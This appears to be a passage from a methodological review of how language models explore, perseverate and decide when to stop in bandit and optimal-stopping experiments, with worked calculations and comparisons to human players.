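The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button that looks most suspicious, so greediness does not explain GPT-5's poor play. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence and repeated its choices too little. The Gemma and GPT-5 results both show models choosing their next pull badly, whether the task penalizes too much repetition or too little.

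### How models compare with people

People also depart from the best strategy in bandit tasks, so such departures are not necessarily unique to language models. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* uses standard experiments from psychology and psychiatry to compare language models with people. It distinguishes random exploration, which comes from variability in a player's choices, from directed exploration, in which the player deliberately chooses an arm because its payoff is uncertain.

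When the payoff rates stayed fixed, models with reasoning enabled showed about as much random and directed exploration as people did. In more complex tasks where the rates changed, the models adapted less well than people, mainly because of weaker directed exploration. Directed exploration matters most when rates change, because an arm left untried for thirty rounds may have improved. The models' regret was still sometimes similar to people's, so the total score alone would not have revealed the difference.

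Other results favour the models more clearly. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* reports that all five models outscored people in the Iowa Gambling Task, and that four of them reacted more strongly than people to penalties. The fifth, GPT-4o, reacted about as strongly as people. Most of the models also beat people at a card-sorting task in which players must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes.

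Two of the four decks in that study were equally good in the long run, so favouring one over the other was not a mistake. In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about evenly between these two decks, but each model favoured one, which resembles the rigid behaviour in simple bandits. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rare penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with frequent, smaller penalties.

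### Staying after a win and switching after a loss

Psychologists often summarise play with two rates. Win-stay is how often a player repeats a choice that has just won, and lose-shift is how often the player changes after a loss. A player who always does both reacts only to the latest result. *Reflection-Bench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, reports a game in which GPT-4o kept to win-stay, lose-shift and missed the larger pattern in the payoffs.

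Later models have tended towards the other extreme, rarely switching after a loss. In the two-planet bandits that Wang and colleagues ran with fixed payoffs, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after between 1% and 3% of losses (lose-shift) at temperature 0, and GPT-4.1 after about 10%.

In those games, rarely switching after a loss isn't necessarily a mistake. If planet X pays 75% of the time and Y pays 25%, a player who has worked this out should stay on X after a loss. All three models chose X in at least 95% of rounds at that temperature. If both planets pay 25%, switching gains nothing. To test whether a model stays too long, the experimenter has to lower the better option's payout rate partway through the game.

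*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 on a two-choice game with changing odds. In each of the game's 250 trials, the model chose planet E or planet V and won or lost 100 coins. The game moved between three hidden states. E won 80% of the time in the first state, 50% in the second and 20% in the third, while V won 20%, 50% and 80% of the time.

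The state changed once the player had picked the target planet in seven of the last ten trials, or after 16 trials if that never happened. The states followed a set cycle under the fixed schedule, while under the random schedule the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 games per schedule and had to answer with a single letter. The models were told in the prompt that the better planet might change several times.

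| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Trials before leaving the old choice | Regret after a change (coins) | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
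| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| People | Reference data | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models stayed with their choice after more than 93% of wins, but they switched after a loss far less often than people did. If each player's chance of switching after a loss were constant, DeepSeek would switch after about 29 losses on average, GPT-5.2 after four or five, and people after two.

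As a rough calculation, suppose a player has been winning on E and thinks there is a 10% chance that E's win rate has just dropped from 80% to 20%. One loss raises that chance to 31%, and a second raises it to 64%. It is therefore reasonable to stay with E after one loss, but a player who still stays after ten is perseverating.

Under the fixed schedule, DeepSeek won 84 times and GPT-5.2 won 120. A player who tossed a coin on every trial would win 125 times on average, because the two planets' chances of winning always add up to 100%. The models could do worse than chance because the game moves to its next stage soon after a player finds the better planet, but can take up to 16 trials to do so if the player doesn't. A player who is slow to find the better planet therefore spends most of the game on the wrong one.

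The comparison between schedules is less secure. Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictable changes made the models more persistent and lowered their regret. But under the random schedule, the game can go from the state that favours E to the even state and back. Under the transition rule, a quarter of the moves from one uneven state to the next follow this path. The published definition of perseveration doesn't exclude these moves, so it would count a correct choice of E as perseveration. That could produce both the longer streaks and the lower regret.

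No state lasts more than 16 trials, so the averages of 19.6 and 27.4 trials must include streaks that continued into the next state, where the old choice may have been right again. The ranking of the models is more believable than the averages, because lose-shift gives a similar ranking and Wang and colleagues calculated lose-shift only within a single state.

The human rate of switching after a loss isn't necessarily the right target. Under the random schedule, Gemini 3 Flash won almost as often as people did while switching after less than half as many losses. DeepSeek's rate of 3.5%, though, is clearly too low.

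These models did better elsewhere when they could reason before answering, but the single-letter format allowed no written reasoning. The card-sorting result also suggests that models can adapt when the feedback is clear. In the standard version of that task, feedback is always accurate, so a wrong answer after a run of right ones is strong evidence that the rule has changed, whereas a loss in the reversal game could be bad luck.

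### What a fitted choice model can separate

Several different processes can produce the same run of repeated choices. Researchers try to tell them apart by fitting a mathematical model of choice to the record. A common version gives each option a value, $Q$, and updates it after each result. If the player chooses E and receives reward $r$, then

$$Q_E \leftarrow Q_E + \eta\,(r - Q_E)$$

The learning rate η is between 0 and 1 and sets how far one result moves the value. The next choice depends on the difference between the two values, and possibly on a habit of repeating:

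$$P(\text{E}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[\beta(Q_E-Q_V)+\varphi h]}}$$

Here h is 1 if the last choice was E and −1 if it was V. The number β is the inverse of the softmax temperature. When β is high, the player nearly always takes the higher-valued option, and when β is zero, values have no effect. This temperature describes the player's choices and is separate from a language model's sampling temperature. The number φ measures perseveration, or how strongly the player repeats the last choice regardless of its value.

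Suppose a player has just chosen E, and E's value is 0.4 higher than V's. The chance of choosing E again is 88% both for a player who follows values closely (β = 5, φ = 0) and for one who simply repeats (β = 0, φ = 2), so we can't distinguish them from the data as long as E stays ahead. The main advantage of a reversal task is that it makes their choices differ. If V moves ahead by 0.4, the first player's chance of repeating E falls to 12%, while the second player's stays at 88%.

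Neither study by Tomás Ward's group included a perseveration term, φ, so β had to account for any habit of repeating a choice. In the study with fixed payoffs, Wang and colleagues capped β at 5, and nearly all the estimates were at that cap. They interpret this as extremely deterministic choice, but suggest adding φ to check.

A quick calculation supports the suggestion. If the rewards are coded as 0 and 1, a planet that gives a reward 25% of the time has a value of about 0.25, while an untried planet keeps its starting value of 0. Even with β at 5, the formula predicts switching about 22% of the time, but DeepSeek at temperature 0 switched after only 3% of losses. Something other than value probably kept it on the same planet, such as a habit of repeating or a preference for one of the labels.

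In the reversal study, the estimates depended on the formula. Wang and colleagues fitted a second version of the formula to the same choices. In this version, a loss on one planet also raised the value of the other, as if the player had imagined the result of the opposite choice. Under the random schedule, DeepSeek's estimated β dropped from 7.5 to 2.5 and GPT-5.2's from 7.0 to 3.8. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against reading a high β as stubbornness.

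The explanation of why each model was rigid also changes between the two versions. In the first, Gemini learned about equally from wins and losses, with learning rates of 0.25 and 0.26. In the second, it learned more from wins (0.38) than from losses (0.15). DeepSeek's learning rate for losses was very low in both versions, between 0.02 and 0.03, so the claim that it mostly ignores losses is better supported.

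Adding the perseveration parameter φ would help, but other tendencies can also make a player repeat losing choices. The player may learn almost nothing from losses, or may prefer the option labeled E. If the formula doesn't account for these tendencies, their effects can be mistaken for perseveration.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a model that only repeats earlier choices, yet predicts play in a reversal task reasonably well because most choices in the task are repeats. Good predictions therefore don't show that a model would switch its choice after a reversal. A better check is to let the fitted model play the game itself. In the paper, Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, switched only weakly when tested this way, and in some runs it did not switch at all.

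An experimenter can also test for repetition directly by showing the model two histories with the same pulls and payoffs for each arm, one ending on the blue arm and the other on the green. The order of pulls shouldn't affect the choice in a bandit with fixed payoff probabilities. If the model tends to choose whichever colour came last, it is either repeating its last choice or giving too much weight to recent results. Varying whether the last pull won or lost would help to separate the two.

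### Why repeating an arm is weak evidence about persistence

Even a clean measurement of perseveration covers only the choice between arms, not the decision to keep playing. In the reversal game with the fixed schedule, DeepSeek won 84 trials and lost 166, which left it about 8,200 coins down. If the game had let it quit with a payoff of zero, quitting before the first trial would have been much better than playing as it did. But the prompt specified exactly 250 trials, so we can't infer from the loss whether DeepSeek would have quit.

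A model whose choice of planet doesn't respond to losses might still stop promptly if the prompt listed stopping as an option, perhaps because the list would draw attention to the running total. Deciding whether to change planets requires comparing the planets with each other, but the decision to leave depends on whether even the better one is worth playing.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) comes somewhat closer to testing persistence, with a task in which players can drop their current goal for another on offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. GPT-5 kept its goals longer than people did but completed almost as many, averaging 36.7 compared with 38.6 for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up its goals somewhat more readily than people did. Players who dropped one goal took up another,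 so the task measured whether they would stick with a goal, not whether they would stop working.

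## Choosing the payoffs of the arms

The payoffs largely determine what a bandit test can show. If the arms are too similar, even a perfect player can't reliably find the best one before the episode ends. If every arm has a high payoff, no player has a good reason to stop, so adding a stop action reveals little.

### Gap and noise

A useful starting point is the number of pulls it takes to tell two arms apart. Suppose a player pulls each of two arms n times and compares the averages. If the arms give 1 with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and otherwise 0, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to luck, is

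$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_1(1-\mu_1)+\mu_2(1-\mu_2)}{n}}$$

A common rule of thumb asks for a gap of two standard errors. Setting the gap $\Delta=\mu_1-\mu_2$ equal to 2SE and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{4\,[\mu_1(1-\mu_1)+\mu_2(1-\mu_2)]}{\Delta^2}$$

For means of 0.6 and 0.4, this is 4 × 0.48 / 0.04 = 48 pulls per arm. For means of 0.75 and 0.25, it is 4 × 0.375 / 0.25 = 6 pulls per arm. When payoffs instead vary around their means with a standard deviation σ, the numerator becomes 8σ². The table applies the rule to four published designs.

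| Design | Arms | Pulls needed per arm | Pulls needed in total | Rounds in the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, hard arms (0.6 and 0.4) | 5 | 48 | 240 | 100 |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, easy arms (0.75 and 0.25) | 4 | 6 | 24 | 100 |
| *TextBandit* (0.65 and 0.30) | 2 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| Austin and colleagues, noisiest version (75, 50 and 25, σ = 12.5) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

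Split evenly among the five hard arms, 100 rounds allow only 20 pulls of each, and one of the four worse arms would then have the highest average about a quarter of the time. UCB and Thompson sampling do better because they stop pulling poor arms early, but bad luck can still make them miss the best arm. A model that misses it in one episode may therefore have explored well.

A very large gap causes the opposite problem, since even the greedy rule does well. It makes sense to include both hard and easy games. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses a mix like this for one-off choices between a gamble and a sure amount. In half of these choices, the sure amount is within 20% of the gamble's average payoff, where a choice reveals most about the player's preferences. One in five choices is easy, to check that the player is following the task.

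Arms with equal payoffs are also useful, because neither is the better choice. When both arms paid 25% of the time, people split their choices 49% to 51%, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues tested usually settled on one arm.

### Payoffs relative to the outside option

If the test has a stop action, the gap between the arms' average payoffs and the payoff for stopping matters as well as the gap between the arms. When stopping earns no points and ends the episode, a player who knows that every arm gains points on average should always continue, and one who knows that every arm loses points on average should stop before the first pull. A model can get both games right just by reading the instructions, so they check whether it has understood the rules. Testing its judgement about when to stop requires uncertain or changing payoffs.

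The usual bandit with payoffs of 0 and 1 would make a poor stopping test. No pull has a negative payoff, so a player who can stop and receive 0 never gains by stopping.

One remedy is to charge for each pull. With a fee of 0.5 points, arms that pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average are worth +0.1 and −0.1 per pull. The player then has to compare each arm with the fee, and that difference is smaller than the difference between the arms. Distinguishing 0.6 from a known 0.5 by two standard errors takes 96 pulls, twice as many as distinguishing it from an arm at 0.4.

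Another option is to make the arm's quality uncertain. Suppose an arm is equally likely to be good or bad. A good arm wins a point 70% of the time and loses one 30% of the time, and a bad arm does the reverse. The first pull is worth zero on average. After one loss, the chance that the arm is good falls to 30%, and the next pull is worth −0.16 points on average. Continuing may still be right, because a good arm could make up for that expected loss over the remaining pulls. The continuation value takes this possibility into account.

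In an ordinary bandit, subtracting the same amount from every payoff changes neither the best arm nor the regret. Austin and colleagues used average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25 in one condition and −25, −50 and −75 in another, which is the same game with 100 points taken off each pull. If players had been able to stop and score zero for the remaining rounds, the best strategy would have been to play every round in the first condition, but to quit in the second once it was clear that every arm lost points on average.

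*Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses a simple prompt that makes the comparison with zero explicit. The "safe" option always gives zero points, while the "risky" option can add or subtract points. The safe option represents stopping, as the old treatment does in the one-armed bandit problem.

A better outside option should make a player stop sooner, and some evidence suggests that models respond this way. *I-CALM* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini factual questions worth 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model answered 85% of them when the prompt gave no payoff for declining, and 69% when declining was worth 0.4 points. It would still have scored more by declining every question, because about 42% of its answers were wrong and an answer therefore earned 0.16 points on average. However, the questions were separate, so declining one did not end an episode.

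### Points, money and words

Points can be worth real money to human players. In the Iowa Gambling Task study, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, people received 15 yuan for taking part and usually another 5 to 25 yuan depending on their score, while the models had no money at stake. People who withdrew midway would have received nothing. That rule matters little in a task with a fixed number of rounds, but it would distort a comparison of how readily people and models quit.

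Payoffs can be reported in words instead of numbers. In *TextBandit*, the harness reports after each pull whether the model earned a token. This loses no information when the only payoffs are 0 and 1, although words would be awkward for payoffs of many different sizes. Four small open models each played 500 games of 25 rounds.

The design is reasonable to copy, but the main result can't be right as reported. *TextBandit* reports a best-arm rate of 89.2% for Qwen3-4B, far above Thompson sampling's 51.1%. That figure is the model's 11,150 tokens divided by its 12,500 pulls, so it is the share of pulls that won a token, not the share that went to the best arm. The best arm gives a token only 65% of the time, so always pulling it would earn about 8,125 tokens. Phi-2's rate of 25.4% is also odd, because even the worse arm gives a token 30% of the time. Unreadable replies might explain Phi-2's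 low rate, but not Qwen3-4B's high one.

The experiment also compared the models with algorithms rather than with the same models playing for numerical payoffs, so it could not have shown what difference the words made, even with correct scores.

### Gains, losses and comparisons

The same payoff can be described in a prompt as a gain or as a loss. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between keeping a third of 600 units (people, hectares of land or similar) for certain and a gamble that would keep all or none. The six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the prompt described the outcomes as losses instead of gains.

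All six models had to answer without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand also describe an earlier comparison of 20 models, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), in which the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. The effect of wording may therefore be small in models that reason before choosing.

These were one-off choices, but a similar effect could distort a stopping test. If a prompt about losses makes a model more likely to gamble by continuing to play, the result will look like over-persistence. Running each game with both wordings would show how much of the behaviour comes from the wording.

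A player may also give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose an arm wins a point 60% of the time and loses one 40% of the time. Its average payoff is +0.2, but a player who counts each loss double would value it at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and stop. Judged by average points, the player stopped too early, but it may have judged the odds correctly. An experimenter can measure this tendency separately by offering single gambles that combine a possible gain with a possible loss, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* does.

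Comparisons between arms can also mislead. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested four models, including GPT-4, on five bandit tasks. The slot machines in these tasks came in fixed groups, mostly pairs. After each choice, the model received the payoffs of every machine in the group. It later chose between machines from different groups without further feedback.

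In one version, the record also included a comparison of the payoffs in each round. This raised average accuracy in the original groups from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the later test from 77% to 73%. The models had apparently learned more about which machine in each pair paid more, but less about how much each one paid. The tasks paid in euros, points or dollars, but differed in too many other ways to show whether the currency mattered.

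The models are old and the drop in accuracy was small, but the finding matters for a stopping test because the better of two losing arms looks good by comparison. A record that gives each payoff as a plain number, without remarks about which arm did better, is safer.

### When an arm's name suggests its value

The clothing recommendation game was part of a larger experiment on arm names. Austin and colleagues also used an abstract bandit and a farm scenario. Each game had ten rounds, and the experiment tested four kinds of name. The names gave a rank ("Highest Reward"), expressed approval or disapproval ("excellent", "awful"), drew on general knowledge ("Arid Desert") or were random strings. In the helpful version, the best arm had the best name, while in the misleading version, the best and worst arms swapped names.

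The table shows regret, scaled from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible), in the abstract bandit with payoffs of exactly 75, 50 and 25.

| Player | Rank names, helpful | Rank names, misleading | Approving or disapproving names, helpful | Approving or disapproving names, misleading | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
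| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The UCB algorithm, which doesn't use the arms' names, scores 0.15 because it tries every arm once, and one pull of each worse arm loses 25 + 50 = 75 of a possible 500 points. Qwen scored a perfect 0.00 only because the arm called "Highest Reward" was the best one. It pulled that arm in every round and never tried another, so its score isn't a sign of good exploration.

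Trusting a name isn't necessarily irrational. The prompt doesn't include the maximum payoff or a warning that the names are meaningless, so a player who gets 25 points from "Highest Reward" has no direct evidence that the name is false. The misleading version therefore partly measures trust in the prompt.

Gemini's choice in one transcript from the clothing game is harder to defend. It was recommending shirts for a cold climate and had already seen that a flannel shirt gave a reward of 25 and a T-shirt gave 50. It still went back to the flannel shirt because flannel suits cold weather, and it never tried the tank top, which gave 75.

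The difference between the models is less certain. Austin and colleagues limited the other two models to 150 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per choice but did not limit Gemini's reasoning. With only ten runs per condition, small differences in the table may also be due to chance.

Several changes to the payoffs and the prompt altered the effect:

- **Negative payoffs.** With payoffs of −25, −50 and −75, Qwen tried all three arms, and its regret with rank names was 0.15 when they were helpful and 0.17 when they were misleading. Negative payoffs also increased exploration without any help from the names. In the clothing game with random strings, OLMo tried 1.2 arms on average when payoffs were positive and 2.8 when they were negative.
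- **Smaller payoffs.** Dividing the positive payoffs by 100 lowered Qwen's regret with misleading rank names from 0.79 to 0.42. The change should make no difference to a player who cares only about relative size. In *I-CALM*, multiplying the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 had little effect.
- **More arms.** With five arms, Gemini's regret with misleading rank names in the abstract bandit rose from 0.27 to 0.60, but the changes were inconsistent across models and settings.
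- **A warning.** Telling Qwen that names might mislead lowered its regret with misleading rank names to 0.47. Adding an instruction to explore lowered it to about 0.25. With helpful names, the two together raised regret from 0.00 to 0.17.

Random noise made little difference, perhaps because even the noisiest version needed only about two pulls per arm.

To study the effect of sign more closely, Austin and colleagues forced the first pull onto the arm with the best name and varied its payoff from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo switched arms much more often after a negative payoff. Austin and colleagues suggest that models expect positive rewards because rewards in their training text are usually positive. A simpler possibility is that the models treat an untried arm as worth about zero, which makes it look better than an arm that has just lost points. Either way, switching from positive to negative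 payoffs changes how much a model explores as well as whether it should stop.

Some researchers deliberately use arm names as clues to the payoffs. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) prompts the model to guess each arm's payoffs from the meaning of its name. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arms called Teacher and Engineer, with Engineer as the riskier, higher-paying choice, and then tested it on Librarian and Trader. With written reasoning, it scored 100% when the names fitted the payoffs and 68% when the payoffs were reversed. Meaningful names are a fair way to test background knowledge, but a stopping test needs neutral names so that the model has to rely on the payoffs.

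### Payoffs that drift or run out

An arm's payoff can change over time whatever the player does, as in a restless bandit, or only when the player pulls the arm, as in a rested bandit. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) studies rotting bandits of both kinds, in which payoffs can only stay level or fall.

Restless payoffs show whether a player notices change. *CogJev* (2026) used a game in which the better arm reverses. Three models chose the new best arm 37% to 55% of the time in the first five trials after a reversal and 83% to 91% of the time in trials 15 to 19. Four others still chose it 43% to 55% of the time in the later trials. Another model, Minitaur, chose the same arm on all 800 trials, although the probability it gave that arm varied between 0.56 and 0.93. Probabilities are worth recording where a model provides them, because they can vary without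 changing the choice.

Falling rested payoffs more closely match work with diminishing returns. Suppose an arm gives 10 points on the first pull and one point less on each later pull, and every pull has a fee of 4 points. After the fee, the first six pulls earn 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 points. The seventh breaks even, and each later pull loses points, so a player who makes ten pulls finishes with 15. The experimenter can change the fee to move the best stopping point and see whether the model's stopping point moves with it.

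Restless payoffs make the decision harder to score, because an arm that is losing now may recover. The instructions should at least say whether payoffs can change, because otherwise a model may keep playing a losing arm on the assumption that it will recover. *Cross-Centaur* tells players of its restless game that an option's quality may change over time, and players of its safe-or-risky game that the payoffs stay the same.

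### Setting and checking the payoffs

The following procedure puts these choices in a workable order.

1. Set the outside option, then work out what each arm is worth after any fee.
2. Include episodes in which the player should keep going and others in which it should stop, and state in the prompt how common each kind is.
3. Use the formula for n to check that the episode is long enough, then run UCB and Thompson sampling on the arms. Redesign the game if they rarely find the best one.
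4. Give the arms neutral names and shuffle both the names and the order between runs.
5. Draw the payoffs in advance so that every player faces the same ones, as *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* did for its game with drifting payoffs.

For example, each pull might cost 5 points and pay either 10 or nothing. A good arm pays out 75% of the time and gains an average of 2.5 points per pull after the fee, while a bad arm pays out 25% of the time and loses an average of 2.5. In half the episodes, one of three arms is good, and in the other half all three are bad. With 60 rounds, the arms are worth trying because a good one could earn more than 100 points. If all three keep losing, the player should leave early.

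Before the test, the experimenter can ask the model to state the reward for a win, the deduction for each pull and the reward for stopping. It is best to ask these questions in a separate conversation so that they don't affect the play. The two games with obvious answers, one in which every arm is known to gain and one in which every arm is known to lose, check whether the model can act on those rules.

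After an episode, the experimenter can ask the model which arm was best, much as Guiomar and colleagues do, and whether that arm was worth its fee. A model that kept pulling but correctly answers that every arm loses points has a different problem from one that answers that it was gaining points.

Another check is whether the model uses the payoffs at all. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) showed models their earlier attempts at a task with a score for each, and concluded from the improvement that the models were maximising the score. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this on coding problems by replacing the true scores with random or reversed ones. Seeing earlier attempts helped in 147 of 360 combinations of problem and model, but true scores worked better than both random and reversed ones in only 14, which suggests that the models gained mostly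 from seeing examples.

A bandit gives a model less to imitate, since the payoffs are the only evidence about which arm is better. The same control is still easy to run by swapping wins and losses in the record and leaving everything else alone. A model that uses the payoffs should then prefer the other arm. If it doesn't, it is probably responding to the arms' names or positions, or to its own earlier choices.

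## Adding an action that ends the task

An experimenter can turn a bandit into a stopping problem by adding a choice such as "stop" to the prompt and having the harness end the episode when the model picks it. The model then has to decide in every round whether any arm is worth another pull.

### The stopping rule

A player should stop when the outside option is at least as large as the continuation value. The continuation value depends on how the player will choose later, so the calculation starts with the last pull and works backwards.

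Let $g$ be the outside option, $h$ the record of results so far and $n$ the number of pulls left. From this point on, the best possible player earns on average

$$V_n(h)=\max\Big\{\,g,\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_a+V_{n-1}(h')\mid h\,\big]\Big\},\qquad V_0(h)=g$$

Here $r_a$ is the payoff of arm $a$ after any fee, and $h'$ is the record with the new result added. The second term inside the braces is the continuation value. Points already won or lost do not appear in the formula, just as the house seller's past waiting costs did not. The formula assumes that the player also receives $g$ when the pulls run out. If the two terms are equal, either choice is correct.

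Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, apply the same recursion to salespeople deciding whether to abandon a phone call. The record is the transcript so far, and there are far too many possible transcripts for the calculation, so they trained GPT-4.1 to imitate the decisions that would have been best, in hindsight, in past calls. On calls it had not seen, the trained model cut total calling time by 36% and kept 130 of 132 sales. A game with one arm and twelve pulls doesn't need this shortcut, because the player can face only 78 different combinations of wins and losses.

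### A worked example

Suppose there is one arm, each pull wins or loses a point, and stopping pays nothing. Before each episode, the harness draws the arm's win probability at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The player knows this but does not see the number. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the chance that the next pull wins is

$$\frac{w+1}{w+l+2}$$

With one pull, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the game is worth 0.

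With two pulls, the first is again worth 0 on average, but its result helps the player decide whether to pull again. After a win, the chance of another win is 2/3, so the second pull is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. After a loss, the second pull would be worth −1/3, so the player stops. Half of all first pulls win, so the game is worth 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

With three pulls, a player who wins the first has two left. The second is worth 1/3. The player has a 2/3 chance of winning it, in which case the third is worth 1/2. If the player loses it, the record is even and the third is worth 0. The two remaining pulls are therefore worth 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A player who loses the first pull should still stop, so the game is worth 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

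Without the stop action, the player's expected gain would be zero however long the game lasted, because good and bad arms are equally likely. The player can expect to gain only because stopping lets them leave a bad arm.

Stopping after one loss is not always right, though. The table gives the value of pulling again after losing the first pull.

| Pulls left after the loss | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
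|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation value | −0.333 | −0.300 | −0.229 | −0.030 | +0.015 |
| Best choice | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Pull |

The next pull loses a third of a point on average, however many are left. But it also has a one-in-three chance of winning, which would even the record and make the arm worth pulling for a while. With ten pulls left, a win would give the player an even record with nine pulls to go, which is worth 0.909 points. A third of that is 0.303, less than the expected loss of 0.333, so the player should stop. With eleven left, the even record would be worth 1.046 points, and a third of that is 0.349, so the player should pull. If the second pull also loses, the player should stop in both cases.

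It is better to report the expected points that each decision gives up than to count wrong decisions, because a count treats small and large errors alike. A model that stops after one loss with eleven pulls left makes a mistake but gives up only 0.015 points. A model that starts with four losses and then uses ten more pulls loses 6.7 points on average over those ten.

### Four ways of ending

The word "stop" can refer to quite different events, and the right time to stop depends on what the player receives afterwards.

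| Form of ending | What the player receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting for good | A fixed amount, often zero | The one-armed game above |
| Swapping an arm with no return | A new arm and the remaining pulls | The pursue-or-quit task of Sukhov and colleagues |
| Cashing out | The winnings, or the best result, so far | Searching until an offer is good enough |
| Ending a run through a tool | Whatever the unfinished or finished work is worth | A coding agent's "finish" tool |

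Giving a model the option to quit permanently is the cleanest test of whether it will leave a losing task. Switching arms is less drastic, and because an untried arm usually has some value, a player should abandon the old arm sooner than if the alternative were earning nothing.

In cashing out, the player stops because things have gone well. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, use a classic version, Pandora's box, to decide how many answers a language model should generate for one prompt. Each new answer costs $c$ and receives a score $v$, and the user keeps the best answer so far. If the distribution of scores is known, the best rule is to stop once the top score reaches the threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

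$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-\tau,\,0)\big]=c$$

At that threshold, the expected improvement from one more answer equals its cost. If every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the solution is $\tau = 1-\sqrt{2c}$, the same threshold as for the house seller. Without a deadline, being able to return to an old offer makes no difference, because an offer that was too low before is still too low later. In practice the distribution is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold as answers come in. Their method matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers while generating 15% to 35% fewer.

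Unlike sunk costs, past winnings can matter here. In the balloon task, for example, a burst wipes out the player's unbanked points, so a player with more of them has more to lose.

Tools that end a run are the hardest to interpret because an agent may call the same tool whether it has finished or given up. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents write a whole software repository, GPT-5 never called the finish tool in 84.5% of tasks. This figure doesn't distinguish runs where it worked until the limit from runs where it stopped without calling the tool. In 49.0% of tasks, Qwen3-Thinking called the tool within 100 turns, which the benchmark counts as too early. These early calls probably reflect overconfidence more than a readiness to quit.

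*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that on the AutoLab benchmark, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after using about a third of its budget. Agents were more likely to stop soon after an improvement than after a long period without one. We would expect the opposite if most of them were giving up on stalled tasks. A test of quitting should therefore offer separate actions for submitting finished work and for abandoning the task.

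### Presenting the choice

How a prompt presents a stop action can change how often a model uses it. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) studied this with conversations instead of tasks, giving models three ways to leave: a tool, a fixed string to write, and a direct question after each reply about whether to continue. Three open models continuing real conversations left between 0.28% and 32% of them, depending on the model and the method. The methods also led models to leave different conversations, so they differ in more than how easy they make leaving.

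With a tool or a string, the model continues by default, and Ensign and colleagues warn that some models may forget in a long conversation that they can leave. Asking the model directly avoids this problem, but some models favoured whichever answer came first or last, and changing the wording could reverse that preference. Qwen2.5-7B also sometimes misread the question, for instance by translating it when the user had been asking for translations. About 22% of its apparent decisions to leave real conversations were this or similar errors.

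In a bandit, the simplest method is to list "stop" beside the arms in every round. This makes the option hard to overlook, but the model may choose it by accident. A player choosing at random from three arms and a stop button would end 94% of episodes within ten rounds. The experimenter should shuffle the stop button along with the arms. The experimenter could also ask two questions in each round, first whether to continue and then which arm to pull. This separates the two decisions, though it also prompts the model to consider stopping every time.

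Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, compared a voluntary exit with a regular check. Four open models worked on simulated household jobs and other text-based tasks for up to 40 steps. In one version, the instructions told the model to write "EXIT" when it was time to stop. In the other, the same model reviewed the record in a separate call after every step and answered yes or no on whether to stop.

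Both versions saved steps, but the loss of successful runs varied widely, and neither version was best for every task. On the household jobs, Mistral-24B's success rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3% with the EXIT instruction and to 57.5% with the check. In simulated science experiments, the model's success rate fell from 15.6% to 11.1% with the EXIT instruction and to 3.3% with the check.

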